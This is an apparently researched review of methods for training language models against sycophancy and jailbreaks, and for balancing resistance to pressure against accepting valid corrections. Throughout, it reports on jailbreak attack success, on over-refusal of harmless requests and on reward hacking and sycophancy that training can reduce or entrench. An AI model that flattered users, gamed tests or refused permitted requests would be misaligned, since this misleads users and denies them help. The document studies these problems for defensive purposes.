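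$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCT}} = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, \tilde{x}), \qquad y \sim p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x).$$

Consistency training uses the model's own answer as the target, whether that answer is right or wrong. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) shows why developers avoid training on an older model's answers. Training Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo lowered its accuracy on the MMLU exam from 90.3% to 66.4%, while training it on its own answers lowered it only to 89.1%.

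Irpan and colleagues also introduced activation consistency training (ACT), which matches the numbers that the model computes internally at each layer for each token. They first copied these activations from a run on the clean prompt into a run on the prompt with the cue. In Gemma 2 2B, this raised the share of questions on which the model avoided the user's wrong answer from 49% to 86%. ACT trains the model to produce the clean activations by itself:

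$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\,\big\| h_{\theta,t,l}(\tilde{x}) - h_{\theta_0,t,l}(x) \big\|^2,$$

where *h* is the activation at token *t* and layer *l*. The average runs over all layers but only over the tokens that the two prompts share at the end, because training on every position made the model unstable. The loss therefore covers only text that comes after the cue.

Attention consistency training (AttCT), from Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, matches attention patterns. An attention head is a component that sets how much each token draws on each earlier token, and these weights form a probability distribution *A*. AttCT minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), a measure of difference that is zero when two distributions are identical, averaged over layers, heads *k* and shared tokens:

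$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AttCT}} = \mathbb{E}_{l,k,t}\,\Big[\mathrm{JSD}\big(A^{(l,k)}_{t}(x)\,\|\,A^{(l,k)}_{t}(\tilde{x})\big)\Big].$$

Rate-matching consistency training (RMCT), by Imran and colleagues, matches how often the model gives the answer that the cue names. It uses reinforcement learning, in which the model samples many answers and a reward makes each kind of answer more or less likely. Let *p̂* be the share of sampled answers that name the cued option when the cue is present, and *p*ᵣ the share without it. For each answer to the prompt with the cue, the reward is

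$$r = -(\hat{p} - p_r)(a - \hat{p}),$$

where *a* is 1 if the answer names the cued option and 0 otherwise. If the model gives the cued option 60% of the time with the cue and 20% without it, each answer naming that option earns −0.16 and every other answer earns +0.24. Training pushes the first rate down until the two match, at which point all rewards are zero.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) point out in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* that a model can minimise all four objectives by ignoring the cue.

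### Gains against flattery and jailbreaks

Irpan and colleagues tested BCT and ACT on four open Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with extended reasoning switched off. To test for sycophancy, they added a user's wrong suggestion to exam questions. To test resistance to jailbreaks, they wrapped harmful requests in role-play and other disguises. They also measured how often the model still answered harmless requests that look harmful. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

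| Measure | Before training | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided the user's wrong answer | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy on MMLU without a cue | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |
| Attack success, ClearHarm | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
| Attack success, WildguardTest | 47.2% | 8.4% | 24.0% |
| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 89.5% | 77.9% | 81.4% |
| Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

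Gemini's gain on sycophancy was small because it already resisted most wrong suggestions. Gemma 3 27B, which had more room to improve, avoided the wrong answer 67.8% of the time before training, 79.5% after BCT and 80.1% after ACT, and its accuracy rose slightly.

BCT nearly eliminated the ClearHarm jailbreaks, but the model then refused about a quarter of WildJailbreak's harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues trained only on prompts where refusal was the right response, so no examples discouraged the model from refusing too much. They expect adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones would solve this, but they did not test it. They also warn that a model trained to ignore irrelevant text might learn to ignore too much.

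Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, reduced the side effects by changing how the training works. BCT uses answers that the developer recorded once, before training. In their method, the model being trained writes its own answer *y* to the prompt with the cue at every step. A frozen copy of the original model then scores that answer as if it were a reply to the clean prompt, and training reduces the gap at each token:

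$$\delta_t = \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, \tilde{x}) - \log p_{\theta_0}(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x).$$

Training on recorded answers reduced the rate at which models gave the user's wrong answer from 15.4% to 11.2%, and the new method reduced it to 8.1%, averaged over three open models of 8 to 30 billion parameters. Accuracy on questions without a cue hardly changed. Han and colleagues also trained an attacker model separately against each defended model, and the new method stopped about 99% of its attacks. They report BCT's defence rate under the same attack as 87% in one place and about 95% in another, so the size of the new method's advantage is unclear.

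The difference in side effects was largest for gpt-oss-20b. Sycophancy training on recorded answers lowered its scores by 15 to 35 percentage points on three tests of science, mathematics and following instructions, while the new method kept them within about 7 points of where they started. After jailbreak training with BCT, its accuracy on all three tests fell below 10%, whereas the new method preserved much more of its accuracy, but not all.

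In both Han and colleagues' and Irpan and colleagues' sycophancy tests, every cue named a wrong answer. Such tests, like those with only irrelevant edits, can't show whether a model has better judgement or has only become less likely to change its answer.

### Correct cues lose their influence too

Gupta and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with all four methods on the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions. A suggested answer, such as "I believe the answer is B", came before each question. The suggestion was correct for 239 questions, about 20%. The models answered with a single letter and no written reasoning.

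All four methods worked by the usual standard. Before training, Gemma switched to a wrong suggested answer 49% of the time on questions it answered correctly without a cue. After training, this rate fell to between 9% (RMCT) and 26% (AttCT). For Llama, it fell from 56% to between 4% (RMCT) and 35% (BCT). The effect was weaker on five types of cue that had not appeared in training, such as an answer planted earlier in the conversation, and BCT did not reduce Llama's average rate on them. Accuracy without a cue fell by at most five percentage points.

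Gupta and colleagues then took questions that each model got wrong both before and after training, and added a cue before the answer options. The cue suggested either the correct answer or another wrong one. The table shows how often each model gave the suggested answer.

| Model and method | Correct cue: before → after | Wrong cue: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 62% → 6% | 57% → 5% |
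| Gemma, ACT | 66% → 9% | 58% → 4% |
| Gemma, AttCT | 66% → 12% | 59% → 8% |
| Gemma, RMCT | 61% → 11% | 56% → 4% |
| Llama, BCT | 63% → 24% | 57% → 17% |
| Llama, ACT | 66% → 18% | 57% → 15% |
| Llama, AttCT | 66% → 21% | 56% → 17% |
| Llama, RMCT | 58% → 5% | 56% → 5% |

Training reduced the influence of correct and wrong cues by about the same amount. The drop for correct cues ranged from 2 points smaller to 7 points larger than the drop for wrong ones. In most rows, training raised the threshold for following a cue without clearly making the model better at telling right cues from wrong ones. Gemma with RMCT is a partial exception, because the little influence that cues still had favoured correct ones more than before.

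A second comparison used cues at four positions in the prompt. Gupta and colleagues call a method selective if correct cues lose at most half as much influence as wrong ones. Correct cues instead lost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much, except with BCT on Llama. The ratio there was 3.55, mainly because BCT barely reduced the influence of wrong cues.

The table also shows that, on questions they could not answer, the original models followed correct suggestions only slightly more often than wrong ones, so they had little selectivity to lose. They did lose the benefit of listening to a user who is right often enough, and the size of that loss depends on how often users are right.

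A correct cue helps only where the model would have been wrong, and a wrong cue hurts only where it would have been right. The original Gemma answered about 45% of questions correctly. When the cue came before the options, a wrong one misled it on about 48% of those questions, and a correct one rescued about 63% of the others. If users are right with probability *r* on every question, following them raises accuracy when

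$$0.55 \times 0.63\, r > 0.45 \times 0.48\,(1-r),$$

which means when *r* is above about 0.38. For Llama, the same calculation gives about 0.43. In the training data only 20% of the cues were right, so ignoring them was the better policy there. With users who are right more than half the time, the same policy would cost both models accuracy. The estimate is rough, since people are probably right less often on questions that a model finds hard.

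### The effect depends on where the cue is

Every training cue came before the question, so Gupta and colleagues tested the effect of moving the cue. The table gives the share of harmful cue-following that each method removed at each position. A negative number means the model followed wrong cues more than before training.

| Model and method | Before the question (as in training) | Just before the options | Just after the options | End of the prompt |
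|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 95% | 89% | 40% | 18% |
| Gemma, ACT | 92% | 79% | 13% | 9% |
| Gemma, AttCT | 91% | 78% | 6% | 3% |
| Gemma, RMCT | 92% | 92% | 54% | 38% |
| Llama, BCT | 72% | 46% | −15% | −21% |
| Llama, ACT | 93% | 70% | 10% | 7% |
| Llama, AttCT | 92% | 67% | 7% | 5% |
| Llama, RMCT | 97% | 92% | 75% | 62% |

A developer who tested ACT only with cues at the start would conclude that it had almost solved the problem, and would miss that it barely helps when a user puts the same sentence at the end. Cues after the options were stronger to begin with, but the gap remains among cues that the original Llama followed at similar rates in either place. For those cues, ACT removed 82% of harmful following when the cue came before the options and 17% when it came after them.

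RMCT on Llama depended least on the cue's position. Its Gemma figures are misleading because, after training, Gemma answered D to about half of the questions even without a cue. A model that keeps answering D looks resistant to any cue that names another letter. With a stricter count that corrects for this, RMCT removed only 18% of harmful following when the cue came just after the options and 10% when it came at the end.

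Consistency training also left the route from cue to answer in place. Gupta and colleagues had earlier found a small group of attention heads that carries cues to the answer. Some of these heads draw on the cued letter, and others pass its effect on to the output. Where a cue still misled the model after training, the researchers reset these heads to their values on the clean prompt. This corrected between 60% and 91% of the remaining errors, compared with 65% for the original Llama and 82% for the original Gemma. Resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%.

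To find where the training had its effect, they copied blocks of attention weights from the trained model into the original one. For ACT and AttCT, copying either of the two blocks below those heads alone reproduced 49% to 73% of the improvement, while copying the block above them reproduced at most 8%. So these methods seem mainly to weaken the signal before it reaches the heads. The test could not locate RMCT's effect, because RMCT also changes other kinds of weights.

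Earlier studies stressed differences between the methods. Gautam and colleagues found that BCT shifts a model's internal activations in a different direction from ACT and AttCT. This is compatible with the results on the heads, because two methods can change a model differently and still leave the same route in use.

### Failed attempts to restore selectivity

One possible cause is the BCT target, which is always the model's answer without the cue. When the suggestion was correct, that answer contradicted it in 144 of the 239 cases for Gemma and 114 for Llama. Gupta and colleagues therefore tried two kinds of target that take the cue into account.

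One treats the cue as evidence of known reliability. Let *p*₀(*a*) be the probability that the original model gives answer *a* without a cue, *K* the number of options and *r* the assumed chance that a cue is right. The target is a random draw from

$$p(a \mid \text{cue}) \;\propto\; p_0(a) \times \begin{cases} r & \text{if the cue names } a,\\ (1-r)/(K-1) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With four options and *r* = 0.8, a cue raises an answer the model gave a 20% chance to 75%. The target should therefore move toward the cued answer when the model is unsure and stay close to the model's original answer when it is confident. The other kind of target uses the answer key. It keeps the model's answer if that is right, switches to the cued answer if only the cue is right, and drops the example if both are wrong.

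Neither the reliability-based targets nor the answer key made BCT selective. Averaged over positions, ordinary BCT lowered Gemma's harmful cue following by 30 percentage points and its helpful cue following by 38. The drops were 19 and 28 points with the reliability-based targets, and 23 and 24 with the answer key. The models lost less of the benefit from correct cues mainly because the training had less effect overall. With cues placed before the options, the answer-key version left Gemma following 21% of correct cues and 11% of wrong ones, a wider gap than at the start, but still fell far short of the criterion. On Llama, neither version clearly reduced harmful cue following across all positions.

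A likely reason is that the training examples contain nothing to show which cues are right. "I believe the answer is B" looks the same whether B is right or wrong, so the model can tell a right cue from a wrong one only by knowing something about the answer, and these small models were wrong on about half the questions.

Other changes helped with position but not with selectivity. When Gupta and colleagues placed the training cues at all four positions, the effect extended to cues at the end of the prompt, but on Llama it halved for cues at the start. On Gemma, they also computed the loss only on the answer, leaving out the prompt and the general instruction data they normally mixed in. This gave the strongest resistance to new types of cue, but correct cues still lost 1.15 times as much influence as wrong ones.

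Training Gemma on its own answers, with no cues, reduced harmful cue following across the four positions about half as much as BCT did, though the same method increased cue following in Llama. Much of BCT's effect on Gemma may therefore have little to do with agreement between prompts.

Gupta and colleagues wrote down their predictions before running the experiments, and 14 of the 27 scored outcomes came out as predicted. The successes include the central one, that every method would make correct cues less effective. Among the failures:

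- Every method should have at least halved harmful cue following on Gemma, but AttCT fell just short.
- BCT should have transferred best to new types of cue, but RMCT did.
- The heads' attention to the cue should have fallen by at least 30% under ACT and AttCT, but it fell by 11% to 14%.
- On Llama, every method's effect should have been at least 30 points weaker after the options than at the start, but RMCT's was only 23 points weaker just after them.
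- The two kinds of improved target should have protected correct cues on Gemma, but they didn't.

They had not planned the same-question comparison of correct and wrong cues in advance, so that result is exploratory.

The experiments were small, with two models (2 and 8 billion parameters), one type of training cue and single-letter answers. Chua and colleagues designed BCT, and Imran and colleagues designed RMCT, for models that reason in writing before they answer, and that reasoning might help a model judge a user's suggestion. However, Gupta and colleagues cite some evidence against this from Tang and Khanna, who trained two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models towards a target equivalent to BCT's and found that the models agreed less with users who suggested the correct answer.

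### Consistent in the wrong behaviour

Consistency training copies the model's behaviour on clean prompts, so its value depends on that behaviour being good. Irpan and colleagues noted that the method could make a model consistently unsafe, and removed training prompts on which the model had behaved badly. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) studied the effects of this training on models that already behave badly.

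Africa and Mani took seven open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and trained one of four faults into each of 108 copies. Some copies exploited flaws in a test instead of doing the task (reward hacking). Some behaved badly in general after narrow training on material such as risky financial advice (emergent misalignment). Others relied on a spurious feature of restaurant reviews, and the rest agreed with users' wrong answers. Africa and Mani then applied seven consistency methods and measured how much the fault changed. Two were BCT and ACT, and the other five had the model generate its own new training answers, for example by choosing the most confident of three attempts or by revising a draft.

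Whether training helped or hurt depended on the fault. ACT lowered reward hacking by 55 percentage points and BCT by 49, and each lowered emergent misalignment by about 17 points. Sycophancy rose by 19 points under ACT and by 10 under BCT, although the BCT increase was not statistically significant. Neither method had a systematic effect on the spurious feature.

This seems to contradict Irpan and colleagues, but their models started out giving mostly good answers to clean prompts. Africa and Mani's sycophantic models were often sycophantic on clean prompts too, so the training target already contained the fault. Africa and Mani had induced the sycophancy by training models to check users' answers to arithmetic problems, using only examples in which the user was right, and the models learned to agree. Gupta and colleagues' models, trained on data in which 80% of the cues were wrong, learned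 to ignore users instead. In both cases, the models learned a general policy that fitted most of the examples and did not learn to check each claim.

Africa and Mani attribute the pattern to how stable each fault is. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed template of validation and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. Two models' answers to the same prompts differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. Training for consistency could therefore strengthen sycophancy, because it is uniform, and reduce reward hacking, because it varies.

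However, the reductions in reward hacking and emergent misalignment may have little to do with consistency. In the control experiment, training models on their own answers, without selection or comparison, reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, about as often as the five methods that generate answers. The control left sycophancy almost unchanged, while choosing the most confident answer raised it by about 4 points and revising drafts raised it by about 8. This suggests that the selection or revision step caused the increase.

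The danger is smaller for models already trained to follow instructions. In such versions of Llama 3.1, the average change in sycophancy was close to zero, compared with a rise of 20 points in the versions without that training. But consistency training also made models comply more with harmful requests. The average compliance score on StrongREJECT, a test of such requests, rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and the score rose in 489 of 494 runs.

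Training a model to respond well in one situation can make it respond badly in another. Gautam and colleagues used BCT to keep Gemma-3-27B-IT calm when a user repeatedly rejected its answers. Its frustration score fell from 4.50 to 0.54 on a ten-point scale, but the success rate of jailbreaks rose from 49% to 87%. They suggest that the model had learned to stay engaged under pressure, which is the wrong response when a user keeps pressing for something dangerous. In another case the side effect was helpful, as BCT against jailbreaks also made the model less sycophantic.

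### Empty solutions and harmful rigidity

Pres and colleagues accept that a model can satisfy a consistency objective without being useful, since it will rarely contradict itself if its answers are vague or overly cautious. They say developers should combine the objective with training that rewards helpful and specific answers, or limit how far the model can drift from its original behaviour.

In an extreme case of this problem, Gupta and colleagues found that RMCT made Gemma give nearly the same answer to every question, which satisfies the objective perfectly. This happened at the five highest of the seven learning rates they tried (the learning rate sets the size of each training step), even though RMCT already penalises drift from the original model. It did not happen at a lower rate, so the proposed remedy can work if developers tune it carefully and check the result.

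The same remedy does less to preserve models' use of correct cues. Gupta and colleagues mixed an equal amount of general instruction data into their BCT runs. Accuracy on clean questions held up fairly well, but the models still stopped following good suggestions. Rewarding performance on ordinary prompts protects that performance, but it doesn't teach the model to follow a user's correct suggestions.

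Pres and colleagues also concede that consistency could make a model rigid in tasks that call for flexibility or attention to context, and they leave open when this happens. They answer that a model that consistently explained its own behaviour would be worth having in high-stakes work even if it were somewhat less accurate, because people could audit it. This is a reason to accept the losses, but it doesn't reduce them. It also concerns consistency between a model's behaviour and its explanation of that behaviour, which BCT, ACT, AttCT and RMCT do not train.

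A third objection is that the approach only moves the difficulty, since someone still has to specify which prompts belong together and how their answers should relate. Pres and colleagues reply that these relations are easier to specify than correct behaviour, and that language models can judge them at scale. This reply is convincing for paraphrases but less convincing for prompts that include a user's suggestion, because whether the answer should change depends on whether the suggestion is right, and judging that can be as hard as answering the question.

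Their objective also allows answers to differ, however. The score φ can encode relations in which one answer should change, as when a model learns a new fact and should then reject statements that contradict it. Models lose the benefit of correct cues when they are trained to give the same answer whatever the cue. Training can instead reward them for following correct cues as well as resisting wrong ones.

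## Can a model learn when to change its answer and when to hold it?

A model should hold its answer against a baseless challenge and change it after a valid correction. Suppose a model correctly answers 10:15 to the train question and the user replies, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The reply contains no new information, so the model should keep its answer. If the model had instead answered 10:05 and the user had replied, "Twenty minutes takes you to 10:00, and the other fifteen to 10:15," the model should change its answer. On a test split evenly between these two situations, any model that changes its answer equally often in both scores 50%, including one that always changes it and one that never does. Only a higher score shows that a model can tell the two situations apart.

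Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measure the two halves separately:

$$\text{yielding} = \frac{\text{right answers that become wrong after a baseless challenge}}{\text{all answers that were right at first}}, \qquad \text{updating} = \frac{\text{wrong answers that become right after evidence}}{\text{all answers that were wrong at first}}.$$

Many tests measure only whether a model holds its answer against a false claim. PARROT, a test by Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer when the prompt includes a false claim from an authority. Other tests mix giving in to pressure with accepting a valid correction. The benchmark SycEval records whether an answer's correctness changes after a standard rebuttal. When *FIGS* (2026) repeated SycEval's procedure, 9 of the 40 answers that a Gemini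 model flagged as sycophantic were valid corrections.

*SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) tests seven widely used assistants, both proprietary and open, on 600 multiple-choice items. It applies three kinds of pressure (doubt, an appeal to authority and an explicit wrong suggestion) and also measures whether the assistant accepts correct suggestions while resisting wrong ones. The assistants differed substantially, and those more willing to change their answers were not necessarily better at choosing which suggestions to accept.

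Frontier models that defer more to users also tend to accept more useful corrections. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave exam questions with a suggested answer to two versions of GPT-5.6 and to Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. For half the questions, the model's first answer had been wrong and the suggestion was correct. Opus 5 adopted 21% of unsupported suggestions from the user, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 was much less sycophantic, but it also ignored most well-supported corrections and distinguished less between the two sources than Sonnet 5 did.

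Differences between models could simply reflect how strongly each one holds its first answer. But when Shapira and colleagues instructed a single model not to defer to the user, it also became less responsive to reliable sources. The drops in deference and responsiveness were closely correlated (0.87 for the frontier models).

### Training on resistance and acceptance together

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, tried to improve both halves at once. They generated training data by having two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, debate trivia questions. The models first answered separately, which made disagreement more likely, and then took turns at persuading and replying. Instructions told the persuader to use logic, emotion or credibility, and told the other model to be accepting or resistant. Each turn produced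 one reply per instruction, so every debate branched into a tree. A reply *y* scores a point if its answer is right, plus the scores of all the replies that follow from it:

$$s(y) = \text{correct}(y) + \sum_{y' \in \text{children}(y)} s(y').$$

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues built each training pair from two replies that gave different answers at the same point in a debate, with the higher-scoring reply as the preferred one. The preferred reply either resisted a wrong claim or accepted a right one. There were more resistance pairs, so they removed some to balance the two kinds. They trained models first to imitate the preferred replies and then with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. For comparison, they trained other copies only to resist or only to accept.

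The test used new debates. In half of them, the other speaker disputed a right answer with a wrong claim, and in the rest, the other speaker corrected a wrong answer.

| Model and training | Kept a right answer | Accepted a correction | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 25% | 66% | 45% |
| Resist-only | 65% | 22% | 44% |
| Accept-only | 21% | 63% | 42% |
| Balanced | 53% | 59% | 56% |
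| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 27% | 59% | 43% |
| Resist-only | 55% | 19% | 37% |
| Accept-only | 28% | 57% | 43% |
| Balanced | 62% | 60% | 61% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, untrained | 55% | 62% | 58% |
| Resist-only | 51% | 14% | 32% |
| Accept-only | 42% | 66% | 54% |
| Balanced | 80% | 69% | 75% |

Resist-only training made Mistral more likely to hold its answer but no better at telling when it should. It gained about as much on the half of the test where it should hold its answer as it lost on the half where it should change it. Balanced training raised the overall score of all three models and improved both halves for the two Llama models. The 70B model learned from debates between much weaker models, so the training data did not need to come from a model as strong as the one being trained.

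The resist-only 70B model did badly even at resisting, probably because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer questions at all. A test that measures only resistance can hide this failure. When a user replied "I don't think so. Are you sure?", the untrained 70B model's accuracy on trivia fell from 73.1% to 40.1%. The resist-only model's accuracy fell by only 0.4 points, but it started at 43.9%. The balanced model scored 73.2% before the challenge and 73.4% after it.

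In one sample debate, the question was who besides Geoff Hurst scored for England in the 1966 World Cup final. The other speaker correctly named Martin Peters. The resist-only model rejected this answer and claimed the goal was an own goal by a German player, while the balanced model accepted the correction.

Balanced training also helped when models worked in teams. When a 70B model debated an 8B model and neither had this training, the team's final accuracy depended heavily on which answered first, because that model was also the first to receive the other's answer. On commonsense questions, a type absent from the training data, accuracy differed by 5.3 percentage points between the two orders. The difference fell to 0.8 points when the 70B model had balanced training.

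Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also found that they could predict with 96% accuracy whether the balanced 8B model would switch answers, using the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative. The two probabilities had equal and opposite weights in the prediction. How confident each speaker sounded made no significant difference. The model had apparently learned to switch when it found the other answer more plausible than its own. This works when a model can recognise an answer that it failed to produce, but it can't help much when the model doesn't know the relevant fact.

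### When training against pressure weakens updating

Ma and colleagues tested whether similar training works when a correction comes with written evidence. They challenged right answers with "I think the answer is …. Are you sure?" and followed wrong answers with a reference note that supported the right answer. The percentages below are averages over four question sets covering common misconceptions, obscure people and things, fact-checking and algebra. The last column counts the sets on which DPO training for both goals lowered yielding and raised updating.

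| Model | Yielding | Updating, reference note | Updating, same note as the user's claim | Both improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% | 3 of 4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% | 2 of 4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% | 3 of 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% | 1 of 4 |

Training a model only to resist pressure could also make it update much less often. On the fact-checking questions, this training lowered Llama-3.1-8B's yielding by 32.9 percentage points and its updating by 53.7. On the algebra questions, training only for updating raised updating by 15.0 points but also raised yielding by 11.7.

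The trade-off did not always appear. On questions about obscure people and things, training against pressure alone lowered the same model's yielding by 41.9 points and raised its updating by 9.6 points. Training for both goals succeeded in 9 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. Three of the seven failures involved Qwen3-8B, which seldom yielded even before training.

This may be difficult partly because models use much of the same machinery for both behaviours. Ma and colleagues ranked neurons by how much they contributed to each behaviour on the questions about misconceptions, and 32 to 45 of the top 50 were the same, depending on the model. Shapira and colleagues found more direct evidence. In each of two open models, they set to zero 1,000 weights chosen only for their role in sycophancy. The models then yielded less to users but also accepted fewer corrections from experts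 and tools, while their other abilities stayed largely intact.

The overlap is only partial. When Shapira and colleagues repeated the selection using reliable sources instead of users, about a third of the weights were the same, compared with 70–85% when they repeated the original selection with different examples of sycophancy. Ma and colleagues tried to exploit this by removing the part that the two behaviours share from the internal directions they used to steer models. Of 36 settings, 10 then improved updating without increasing yielding, up from 5.

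In their test of updating, every reference note supported the right answer, so a model that accepted anything labelled a reference note would get a perfect updating score. Training on such data may teach a model to accept any note with that label.

### Cues that are right half the time

Reinforcement learning can avoid this problem by making the cue useless as a guide. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, added claims such as "90% of people believe option B is better" to questions with two options. The claim named the right answer half the time. The model reasoned in writing before it answered, and received these rewards, plus a small bonus for using the required format:

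| | Cue is right | Cue is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers correctly | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Model answers wrongly | −0.3 | −0.5 |

Wang and colleagues argue that the best policy under these rewards is to ignore the cue entirely. The numbers actually favour leaning against it, because a correct answer gains 2.0 points over a wrong one when the cue is wrong but only 1.3 when it is right. If *q* is the probability that the model would give the cued option without the cue, choosing that option pays only when

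$$1.3\,q > 2.0\,(1-q), \quad \text{that is, when } q > 0.61.$$

Either way, the reward is for correct answers. It does not teach the model to judge a cue's merit, but it may still help the model recognise when a suggestion is right. These are Qwen3-4B's accuracies on questions from subjects not in the training data.

| Prompt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | 77.0% | 84.4% |
| Majority opinion, right | 83.8% | 91.9% |
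| Majority opinion, wrong | 70.1% | 83.3% |
| Authority, right | 82.5% | 87.9% |
| Authority, wrong | 73.1% | 75.6% |

All five figures rose, partly because the model became more accurate even without a cue. Relative to its no-cue accuracy at each stage, a wrong majority opinion lowered accuracy by 6.9 points before training and 1.1 points after, while a right one raised it by about 7 points both times. So the model became more selective about which opinions it followed. None of the four consistency-training methods produced a comparable gain in the tests by Gupta and colleagues.

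The gain did not clearly extend to appeals to authority, which the training did not include. The harm from a wrong appeal rose from 3.9 to 8.8 points, and the benefit of a right one fell from 5.5 to 3.5. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, however, the harm fell from 13.9 to 4.6 points. The test had only 432 questions, so differences of a few points may be noise.

In a separate test with only correct appeals to authority, Qwen3-4B's benefit from the appeals rose from 7.3 to 12.7 points. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model verifies claims instead of rejecting them. A model that had become more deferential would show the same result, so the test needs to also include wrong appeals on the same questions.

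The balance of right and wrong cues in training mattered. When every training cue was wrong, the model learned to move away from whatever the majority chose. The share of answers that stayed the same after a wrong majority opinion rose from 63.6% to 84.2%, but the share that stayed the same after a right one fell from 90.4% to 71.2%.

Supervised training, in which a model imitates written examples, gave mixed results on the same questions. It raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy without a cue but cut Qwen3-1.7B's from 84.3% to 52.1%. In a sample of 50 pieces of reasoning, 89% contained phrases about thinking independently, but only 12% drew on relevant knowledge, compared with 87% after reinforcement learning.

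### Putting the source's reliability into the training data

A model can't learn to prefer reliable sources if nothing in its training depends on reliability. Yang and Yeung (2026) show this in *Resist, Update, Reject* with training data that reward a model for resisting bare pressure and for following a source that offers testimony. No label depends on whether the source is reliable, so the developer can only choose how much weight to give to following testimony. Yang and Yeung varied this weight for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then tested the model with a reliable source and with one whose testimony was worthless because it was right only half the time.

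| Weight on following testimony | Followed the reliable source | Rejected the worthless source |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 85% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 30% |
| 1 | 83% | 3% |
| 2 | 97% | 0% |
| Untrained model | 67% | 52% |

If a model can't tell the sources apart, the two percentages add up to 100. They add up to 119 for the untrained model and to between 84 and 108 for the trained ones. Training therefore removed the model's slight ability to tell the sources apart.

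Yang and Yeung's remedy is a set of puzzles in which the right response depends on reliability. The model first weighs some clues and chooses between two answers, and the clues imply a probability *p* that its choice is right. A source then names the other answer and states that it is right with probability *r*. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the first answer is right becomes

$$\frac{p\,(1-r)}{p\,(1-r) + (1-p)\,r},$$

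which is below one half exactly when *r* is greater than *p*. If the clues make the model's answer 80% likely, a source that is right 70% of the time should leave the answer unchanged, because it is still 63% likely. A source that is right 90% of the time reduces it to 31%, so the model should switch.

| Method | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 64% |
| Rule stated in the prompt, no training | 72% |
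| Supervised training on the right responses | 50% |
| DPO | 84% |
| IPO, another form of preference optimisation | 86% |

After preference optimisation, the model followed the rule of requiring a more reliable source when its own evidence was stronger. It also learned to reject a "senior expert" whose stated accuracy was 50%. This is better discrimination, because a model that had only become more or less stubborn could not follow both rules. DPO also worked on Llama-3.1-8B, with an average of 87%.

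Supervised training on the same right responses failed. Preference optimisation may have worked because it also shows the model a wrong response to avoid, but the experiment doesn't establish this. Preference optimisation also isn't enough by itself. Ma and colleagues used DPO too, and it often failed to improve both behaviours, while the model in the table above lost its discrimination through preference training on labels that didn't account for reliability.

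The learned rule is also narrow. Accuracy was 81% when the source gave its reliability as a percentage instead of a decimal, but 43% when it used a phrase such as "3 of 4 comparable cases". Accuracy was 66% for reliability values that had not appeared in training. When an independent audit contradicted the source's claim about its own reliability, the trained model followed the audit 25% of the time, compared with 46% for the untrained model. A dishonest source could therefore exploit the training by overstating its accuracy.

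An alternative is to remove the pressure while the model is answering. In *Resist and Update*, Yang and Yeung (2026) run the model a second time on a prompt that keeps the evidence but omits the pressure, then copy the internal activations that carry the answer into the original run. On their puzzles, the model resisted all the pressure and accepted all the valid evidence, whereas after supervised training to resist, it accepted only 1% of the evidence. On ordinary exam questions, the method stopped three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from giving in to insistent users, which they had done 58–90% of the time. It also made them follow reliable corrections more often.

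But whoever prepares the second prompt must already know which words are pressure and which are evidence. That is easy when the two are in separate sentences but hard when one sentence contains both. A version that needs no second prompt resisted 73% of the pressure and accepted 97% of the evidence.

### What information does the model need?

Some corrections contain everything needed to check them. If a user adds twenty minutes and then fifteen to 9:40, the model can check each step, no matter who the user is. When a correction rests on a fact that the model can't verify, the right response depends on the two quantities in Yang and Yeung's rule: how likely the model's own answer is to be right and how reliable the source is. It also depends on whether the source has independent information, because a second source that repeats the first adds no evidence.

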